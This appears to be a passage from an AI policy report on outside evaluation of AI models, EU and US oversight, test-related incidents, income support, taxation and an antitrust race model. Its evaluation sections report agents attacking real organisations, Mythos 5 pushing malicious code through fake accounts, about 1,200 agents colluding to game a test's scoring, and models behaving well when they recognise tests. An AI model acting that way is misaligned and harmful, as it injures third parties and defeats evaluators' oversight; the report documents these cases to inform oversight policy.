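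A more ambitious voluntary exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for model releases, so it can cover models that never reach the public. But companies that dislike the terms can decline to take part.

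In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and cannot veto their findings. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Unlike testers who see only the finished model, embedded assessors can observe a model during training and question the people who build it.

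| Arrangement | What the testers see | Who controls publication | Who can act on a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing | Whatever the company offers | Often the company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Assessors at OpenAI | What falls within an agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays | OpenAI |
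| EU AI Act | What the European Commission demands | The Commission | The Commission, through orders and fines |
| US bills | Differs by bill | A new federal regulator | The regulator, which could block dangerous models |

Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. He is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Redactions can also keep readers from checking those findings, as they did with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

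Gyges goes further and suspects an attempt to evade oversight, but outside scrutiny has already helped uncover an incident Anthropic had missed. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set they had overlooked, which led them to a fourth break-in, from January.

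Another problem is that developers may pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models. Anthropic, however, is paying the consulting firm Accenture for similar work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company also thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

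The law gives the European Commission much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. A company with sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an early use of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily sent documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, whereas a voluntary tester could only have asked again.

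American officials have no such powers yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and another would require approval before release.

### Misuse: test scores and real laboratories

Most tests for biological danger score a model's answers to questions. These tests are quick and cheap, but a high score doesn't show that the model would help a beginner in a laboratory, who may not know what to ask, may misread the answer, or may lack the practical skill to follow it.

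*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This result is reassuring about those models, and it is also a good reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that a model would help an attacker.

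The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect, though. If 5% of novices completed the tasks without AI and 10% completed them with it, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would detect the difference only about one time in five. The result also may not apply to trained biologists who lack one skill.

Newer models could change the answer. On METR's faster trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grew about sixteenfold between mid-2025 and late 2026. That trend is based mainly on software tasks and may not carry over to work done by hand. But a model that can follow a long project might notice and correct a beginner's mistakes along the way, and this may have been where mid-2025 models were least useful. UK AISI has also begun testing whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the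 original tools will protect people less.

Hong and colleagues published their results more than six months after the release of the models they tested, and a regulator can't wait that long for every new model. It could use written tests for each model and repeat the laboratory trial about once a year to check whether officials are still interpreting the written scores correctly.

Hacking is easier to test because the test can closely resemble a real attack. UK AISI lets models attack simulated computer networks, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. The institute also tests safeguards, and in February it introduced an automated technique that could get around the protections of even the best-defended systems, so a model that passes a safeguard test one month may fail the next.

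A mandate therefore gives officials better information about hacking than about biology. It does little about developers outside the law's reach. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but a bad result can't stop a model's release once anyone can download its weights.

### Misalignment: when a model recognises the test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its evaluation results will be misleadingly good.

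Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 300 tests, testers have only a 5% chance of seeing no harmful behaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, that chance rises to 74%, even though the model is just as dangerous.

The UK institute ran into this problem when it investigated its own incident. In July 2026, its staff gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

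*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether more evidence would have stopped the model. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it worked from, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even the lower figure is worrying for an agent that works unsupervised.

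Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Most of them could therefore have passed a mandatory evaluation that relied on asking models what they would do.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the extent to which better training, rather than recognition of the test, explains the newer models' behaviour. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

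The same uncertainty affects earlier reassuring findings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though some models often refused to do the research. This is some evidence of good behaviour, but its strength depends on how often the models recognised the tests.

Bad results are harder to dismiss, even if a developer argues that the model misbehaved only because it knew that nothing in the test was real. A model that attacks only when it thinks its targets are fake can still hurt someone, because it may mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation.

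Reading a model's reasoning helps, but not reliably. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepts such reasons will miss the danger. For example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI.

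Testers could make their simulations more convincing, but that is difficult. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. Access to training records would help more, because testers wouldn't have to fool the model to look for rewards that encourage bad behaviour.

### Structural risk: why one model is the wrong thing to test

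Suppose a test shows that a model lets accountants do their work twice as fast. If lower prices double the demand for accounting, employment stays the same, but if demand doesn't change, half the accountants are no longer needed. The model gets the same score in both cases because the test doesn't measure demand.

Concentrated power raises a similar problem. A company that supplies every ministry and bank may have far more influence than it would if ten companies sold equally capable models. A tester can find out what each model does, but not who would control the ministries' access to it in a dispute. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale dangers that the Commission expects developers to address, and the list includes neither job losses nor concentrated power.

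Some tests do bear on structural risk. Assessors could check whether a developer has secretly trained a model to favour its own executives, and UK AISI has studied how well chatbots persuade people. Studies of how people use AI also provide useful evidence. The institute has run a pilot study of workers' productivity. It has also studied what work AI agents are doing by analysing 177,000 tools available to them. Governments could require companies to provide data for such studies, but a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not produce that data.

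### When the test does the damage

The attack on Hugging Face in July began as a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI was running on agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working for METR, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate (beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

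OpenAI's test therefore caused the kind of harm it was meant to help prevent. It also measured hacking ability badly, because many of the agents were working on the scoring system instead of the task.

The other incidents had different causes. A setup mistake connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, and Meta made a similar error. UK AISI had turned internet access on deliberately. In 10 of its 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains. The institute's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later reported no real-world harm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common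 failure was a lack of monitoring.

A mandate could increase these risks by requiring more tests. If each round of testing has an independent 0.5% chance of an escape, 200 rounds a year give a 63% chance of at least one. Cutting the risk per round to 0.05% would lower the yearly chance to about 10%. A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore set security standards for whoever runs them, including live monitoring and the power to shut a test down. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

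However, security can make a test less informative. An agent without internet access can do less harm, but the lack of access is also an obvious sign that its environment is artificial. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its hacking tests. That is the right choice for the most capable models, even though it makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

After the July attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. Outside investigations can disclose more than a company's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that OpenAI's account left out almost all of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's included it. METR investigated by invitation, but a mandate could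 guarantee investigators the same access after every serious incident.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

The Commission may soon test the extent of its powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its October requests.

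The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. The answer may also differ between a model already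 on sale and one that existed only inside the company.

If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules are much weaker against misalignment than against misuse, because the most worrying models may cause harm before release. The Commission's reading, if correct, might lead researchers to avoid dangerous but useful experiments for fear of a fine. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned machine-learning researchers that the Act could apply to their work. Legislators could reduce both problems by keeping the exemption for contained experiments and ending it once a model reaches somebody else's systems.

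### Starting before the testers are ready

With strong political support and recruits from leading AI companies, Britain got its testing body, UK AISI, running in about a year. UK AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and in November 2024 it published its first joint pre-release test of a model with its American counterpart. Even so, less than two years later it failed to keep one of its own tests under control.

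Most countries would start further behind. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. At METR's faster rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold in that time. Skilled people are also scarce. Placing six assessors at each of five companies would take 30 specialists, roughly as many as the British institute had on its whole technical team in May 2024.

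Weak testing may be worse than none, so passing a mandate before hiring skilled testers is risky. Suppose 10 new models are dangerous, and each would do one unit of harm if released untested. Unskilled testers catch two, so eight reach the public with an official pass. If users trust the pass and take fewer precautions, each of the eight might do twice as much harm, for a total of 16 units, compared with 10 without testing. Skilled testers who catch eight would reduce the total to four. In this example, the mandate reduces harm only if testers catch more than half of the dangerous models.

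Officials can avoid much of this by publishing which dangers the testers looked for, how much time and access they had, and what they could not rule out, instead of issuing passes. If timelines are short, the quickest useful law would give existing testers, such as METR and UK AISI, a right to examine internal models and would require companies to respond to their findings. The government could take over more of the testing as it hires its own experts, and add powers to restrict models only for dangers its staff can already measure well. Today, that would put hacking first, then biology, then misalignment.

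## Income support and other safety nets

A government can prepare to support accountants who lose their jobs to AI, even though no test of a single model can show how many will. Four tools are available, and each suits a different kind of job loss.

| Tool | What it does | Job loss it suits | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance that expands automatically | Pays part of a lost wage, for longer when unemployment is high | Sudden and widespread, but temporary | People never had a job to lose, or never find another |
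| Retraining | Prepares people for a different occupation | Slow, and limited to some occupations | New jobs don't appear, or AI soon takes those too |
| Wage insurance | Makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job | Moderate, with jobs available at lower pay | Employers aren't hiring |
| Broad cash payments or public ownership stakes | Give people an income that doesn't depend on work | Deep and lasting | Most people keep their jobs, so the money is poorly targeted |

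Retraining depends on new jobs appearing, while broad payments make most sense if many do not, so a government that chooses only one is relying on a particular forecast of the job market.

### AI and jobs in 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but it may be making it harder for young people to start a career. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

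The three economists call these findings early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Both results could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café widens the employment gap in programming but isn't unemployed.

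Other evidence also suggests that the effects appear in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people there are taking longer to find new jobs. But AI probably isn't the main reason that searches take longer in general. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the fall in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at companies using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

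Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact on the US labour market so far, a month after his colleague Amodei had suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". McCrory was describing the present, while Amodei was warning about the future. The present evidence is too weak to justify replacing wages for everyone, but it is a good reason to check whether existing programmes would help someone who never gets hired.

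### Unemployment insurance that expands by itself

American states pay unemployed workers part of their former wage, usually for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 the Extended Benefits programme has added weeks when a state's unemployment is high. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) notes that the extra weeks can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. It suggests an automatic extension that works the same way in every state. It also cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

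Sarma and colleagues want governments to build payment systems years before job losses appear, and the pandemic is the clearest example of why. In spring 2020, new American unemployment claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than six million. Congress approved extra money within weeks, but many states ran their programmes on outdated computer systems. Anthropic, citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, writes that these systems were overwhelmed, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Congress chose a flat supplement of $600 a week partly because many states could not quickly calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage.

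Backlogs outlast the emergency that causes them. Suppose a state can process 50,000 claims a week and receives 250,000 a week for five weeks. A million people are then waiting, and even if nobody else applies, the state needs another 20 weeks to process their claims.

An automatic programme also needs a good trigger. Anthropic would mainly use the unemployment rate, which is familiar and regularly measured but counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Some analysts nevertheless thought the labour market was strong, and a workforce can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

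In a workforce of 1,000 people, 40 of them unemployed, the unemployment rate is 4%. If another 20 lose their jobs and keep looking for work, the rate rises to 6%. If those 20 stop looking, it rises only to 4.1%, although just as many people have lost their income. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch other measures, including wages and the share of people in the labour force. A trigger could also use the proportion of 25-to-54-year-olds who have jobs, which falls when people lose their jobs whether or not they keep looking, with a separate measure for younger workers.

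New graduates usually haven't earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would consider monthly payments for people who had used up their benefits and for new job seekers who had searched for some time without finding work. The 2026 evidence suggests that new job seekers may need help well before unemployment gets that high.

### Retraining and wage insurance

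Anthropic's review of the research finds weak support for traditional government retraining schemes, but significant income gains from shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries.

Simpler help with job searches can also be effective. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a programme designed to get people back to work faster, with 23,549 people claiming unemployment insurance. Most of the gains in wages and employment appeared within six months and lasted at least another year. The benefits were particularly large for older and lower-income workers. Each dollar spent saved the state an estimated $2.64.

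This is strong evidence for such help in an ordinary labour market. But the trial ran from February 2022 to September 2023, when American employers had many vacancies. If there were only one opening for every ten applicants, better advice might change who gets hired without adding any jobs.

Training takes longer to repay its cost. Suppose a course costs $20,000, including lost pay, and raises a worker's earnings by $8,000 a year. It pays for itself after two and a half years. If AI takes over the new occupation after two years, the worker has lost $4,000 and has to start again. Retraining is much better suited to a long timeline, although short courses for jobs employers are already trying to fill carry less risk.

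Wage insurance is for people who can find work only at lower pay. For example, if someone goes from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $10,000 a year, typically for a limited period. Anthropic cites American research in which the policy raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

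Both tools could do harm if the demand for human work falls permanently. Anthropic warns that some measures for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by strengthening the link between income and employment. Wage insurance, for example, pays nothing to someone who can't find any job. These programmes should therefore have expiry dates, so that legislators have to check whether jobs are still available before renewing the programmes.

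### Guaranteed income and ownership

The best American evidence on unconditional cash comes from a trial organised by OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,000 people randomly assigned to receive $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 assigned to receive $50 a month. The participants were low-income residents of Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

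| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
| --- | --- |
| Share of participants in the labour market | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Participants' working time | Down 1–2 hours a week |
| Participants' own income, without the payments | Down about $1,800 a year |
| Average time out of work | Up 0.8 months, from 7.8 |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Well-being | Higher in the first year, then no difference |

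Partners also worked less, and household income from other sources fell by 28 cents for each dollar received, so a household that got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group was about $8,200 better off. People spent most of the freed time on leisure, and education did not increase significantly. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments raised spending and improved financial health in the short term, but might not improve households' finances in the long term.

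The trial is good evidence that cash supports people's living standards without causing most of them to stop working, and fairly good evidence that it doesn't lead to better careers. Other trials found broadly similar effects on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, examined 30 randomised trials. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points, but it fell by 3.2 points in the four largest trials, which deserve more weight because small trials produce erratic results. The OpenResearch trial is presumably one of those four, so the paper's findings aren't fully independent of it.

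No trial of this size can show what would happen if everyone received the money. The larger payments cost $12 million a year, spread over 19 counties, which is far too little to affect rents, prices or local wages. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the US economy. Taxpayers would have to fund it, whereas nobody in the trial paid higher taxes for the payments. People might also decide differently about work if they expected the payments to last for life.

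How much the fall in working hours matters also depends on the labour market. Wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly during the trial, so working less meant giving up real opportunities. If AI had left too few jobs to go round, one person working less might give somebody else a job, and the fall would be less of a drawback.

Governments could also give people a share in the profits of AI. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It wants the government to start before disruption is visible because such accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $5,000 grows to about $19,300 in twenty years but only about $7,000 in five, so on a short timeline an account would cover only about seven months of payments at $1,000 a month.

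AI shares might do much better in the scenario where workers do badly. If they rose fivefold in five years, the account would hold $25,000, or about two years of payments. Ownership is therefore a useful hedge, but it doesn't replace cash for someone who loses a job next month, and the shares could collapse if investors have overestimated AI.

### Plans sorted by severity

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of ideas from outside experts and sorted them by the level of disruption they were meant for. Training grants and tax changes would suit nearly every scenario. Special help for displaced workers and taxes on AI use would suit moderate job losses, while public investment funds and new kinds of tax would suit rapid ones. The 2026 framework, which Brookings says is the first from a leading AI developer, attaches unemployment rates to a similar sequence.

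| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, better job matching |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people who have no other benefits |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support that converges on a common minimum, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income |

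Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in making job losses easier to accept. But it accepts that AI companies may have to pay more tax, and if unemployment reached 10%, it would support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every company.

The categories leave a large gap. American unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression, so 15% would be a disaster but still fall short of the last category. We also can't tell from the rate alone whether the jobs will return. If unemployment rises to 10% in a recession, longer benefits may be enough, but if it reaches 10% on the way to 30%, the government should already be preparing permanent support.

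The framework cites a 2024 paper by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh for a scenario in which output doubles while wages collapse. In their model, AI gradually learns to do increasingly complex tasks. If there are always some tasks AI can't do, people can keep moving to those, and wages may rise indefinitely. If AI can eventually do everything people can, wages collapse, and they may fall before that point if automation outpaces investment in the machines and buildings that make workers productive. Economic growth is therefore a poor signal for when to withdraw income support, because output could boom while most people's earnings fall.

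One idea from the 2025 collection is much less robust. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a programme for workers displaced by automation that might start with about $700 million a year. If AI displaced a million workers, that would be $700 each. The programme could grow, but officials would still have to decide whose job loss was due to AI. That is hard after a dismissal and nearly impossible when a company never advertises a vacancy. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it pays whether or not AI caused the job loss.

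### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments would need more money for benefits while collecting less from taxes on wages. CFG warns that automation could shift income from workers to companies, which often pay lower tax rates in Europe, and from European companies to foreign AI providers.

Suppose a company in Europe pays €60,000 a year to employ someone, and the government collects €24,000 of that in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces the worker with a foreign AI service that costs €20,000, so its profit rises by €40,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the government collects €10,000 from the extra profit. Its revenue is still €14,000 lower than before, and if the worker also needs €20,000 in benefits, its budget is €34,000 worse off. New companies and cheaper products might eventually make up for this, but the government has to pay the benefits right away.

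CFG doesn't offer a ready replacement. Higher corporate taxes could drive companies abroad, and taxes on AI could slow its adoption and cause disputes with the countries that supply it. Forcing companies to keep human workers would protect tax revenue for a while but leave Europe less competitive, which CFG calls a trap. It considers tax reform critical if AI automates its own research and less urgent if progress stalls. It wants governments to start while labour markets are stable.

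Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood have suggested studying different taxes for different stages. While people still do most of the consumption, governments could tax the tokens (units of text or other output) that people buy from AI companies. If AI systems came to use a large share of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better. Both taxes could discourage useful investment, so high rates would be a mistake if the job losses never came.

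A value-added tax, a tax on consumption, depends less on the forecast. It collects the same amount from €100 of spending whether the money came from wages, dividends or benefits, and moving a company's headquarters abroad doesn't avoid it. The United States is the only G7 country without a national one. But poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so the tax would hit them harder unless the government returned some of the revenue to them.

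### Safety nets in the six cases

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Almost no protection. Rushed payments are also a target for AI-assisted fraud. | Little protection, though secure payment systems could also deliver aid after an attack. |
| Misalignment | No direct protection. | No direct protection. Financial security might make it easier for people to accept limits on AI. |
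| Structural risk | Very useful if payment systems are ready. Retraining and new investment accounts come too late. | Strongest. Governments have time to test programmes, reform taxes and build up public assets. |

Safety nets help almost entirely with structural risk, and with only part of it. Cash can replace a lost wage, but it can't stop a few companies from gaining too much power. For a short timeline, the best investments are faster claims systems, secure identity checks and a law that extends benefits automatically. These are also useful in an ordinary recession or another pandemic, so most of the money would not be wasted if AI never caused mass unemployment.

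### Cost, control and consent

A permanent universal payment would be much harder to justify if the disruption never came. At $3.1 trillion a year, it would require large tax rises or cuts elsewhere, and most of the money would go to people who still had jobs. Automatic benefits don't have this problem because spending rises only when the trigger is met. Smaller schemes can still do harm. Tax credits for retaining workers, for example, may keep unproductive companies in business, as Anthropic acknowledges.

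Dependence on public payments could also give officials dangerous power. Workers can strike, but people who live on a government payment have little to withhold except their votes. CFG fears that this loss of economic bargaining power would make it harder for democracies to restrain whoever controls advanced AI. A president who could suspend payments to a city could use that threat to suppress opposition there. Legislators can reduce the danger by fixing eligibility and amounts in law, giving recipients a right to appeal in court, and putting some of the wealth in accounts that individuals own.

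Public ownership creates a different conflict, between citizens' dividends and safety regulation. Suppose a national fund owns 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a safety regulator wants to delay the company's next model. If the delay would cut the company's value by a fifth, the fund would lose $20 billion, and citizens who expected a dividend might oppose the delay. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would have less at stake in any one decision, but it would be a weaker hedge against AI companies taking most of the gains.

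Finally, a good safety net might lead the public to accept faster automation. Sarma and colleagues argue that lasting political support for AI investment depends on a credible commitment to manage the disruption. Such acceptance is an advantage if AI is safe, but if the main danger is misalignment and the timeline is short, public resistance might have given researchers more time.

This effect is probably small, because AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for the public to accept job losses elsewhere. Leaving people without an income would also be a cruel and unreliable way to slow AI. A government facing sudden mass unemployment might respond to voters' anger about lost jobs by banning useful applications, while leaving dangerous research alone.

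## Antitrust and cooperation between developers

Safety nets do not address corporate power. That is left to antitrust law, which lets governments and private plaintiffs act against companies that monopolise a market or agree not to compete. In AI, competition reduces some risks and increases others. Each of five strong developers would have less power over customers and governments than a single developer would. But the five may neglect safety as they race one another, and criminals would have more suppliers to try. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of having weak safeguards, the chance that at least one developer has weak safeguards is 10% with one developer and 41% with five.

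Governments can use three instruments:

- Merger control and break-ups keep companies separate or split them up.
- Access rules leave a company whole but make it share something with rivals, or make it easier for customers to leave.
- A safe harbour protects competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate for a specified purpose, such as safety.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI:

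1. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rivals, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that ability matters much more than corner-cutting.

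Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. Their safety level is therefore μ/(en), capped at 1. More teams means less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

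Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas in three invented cases.

| Case | Teams | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
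| | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

In the first case, a disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as teams learn more about their rivals. A leader that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

Either result can reverse. In the second case, ability matters so much that only weak teams gain by taking risks. If teams know only their own ability, five teams are safer than two, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In the third case, teams are safer when they know everyone's ability than when they know only their own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead.

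In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now routinely compare their models with their rivals', so the last column probably describes the present better, although unreleased models are still partly secret.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single winner, equal hostility between all teams, and a disaster that depends only on the winner's precautions. Real developers release one model after another, so they can learn from a small accident, or lose customers over it, before a larger one happens. The model also leaves out misuse and counts any AI that works as a success, including safe AI that a company then uses to take over a government.

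### Mergers and break-ups

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is the opposite of what antitrust officials usually want. OpenAI's charter makes a similar commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). That would end one race, but it would also leave fewer companies able to check the winner.

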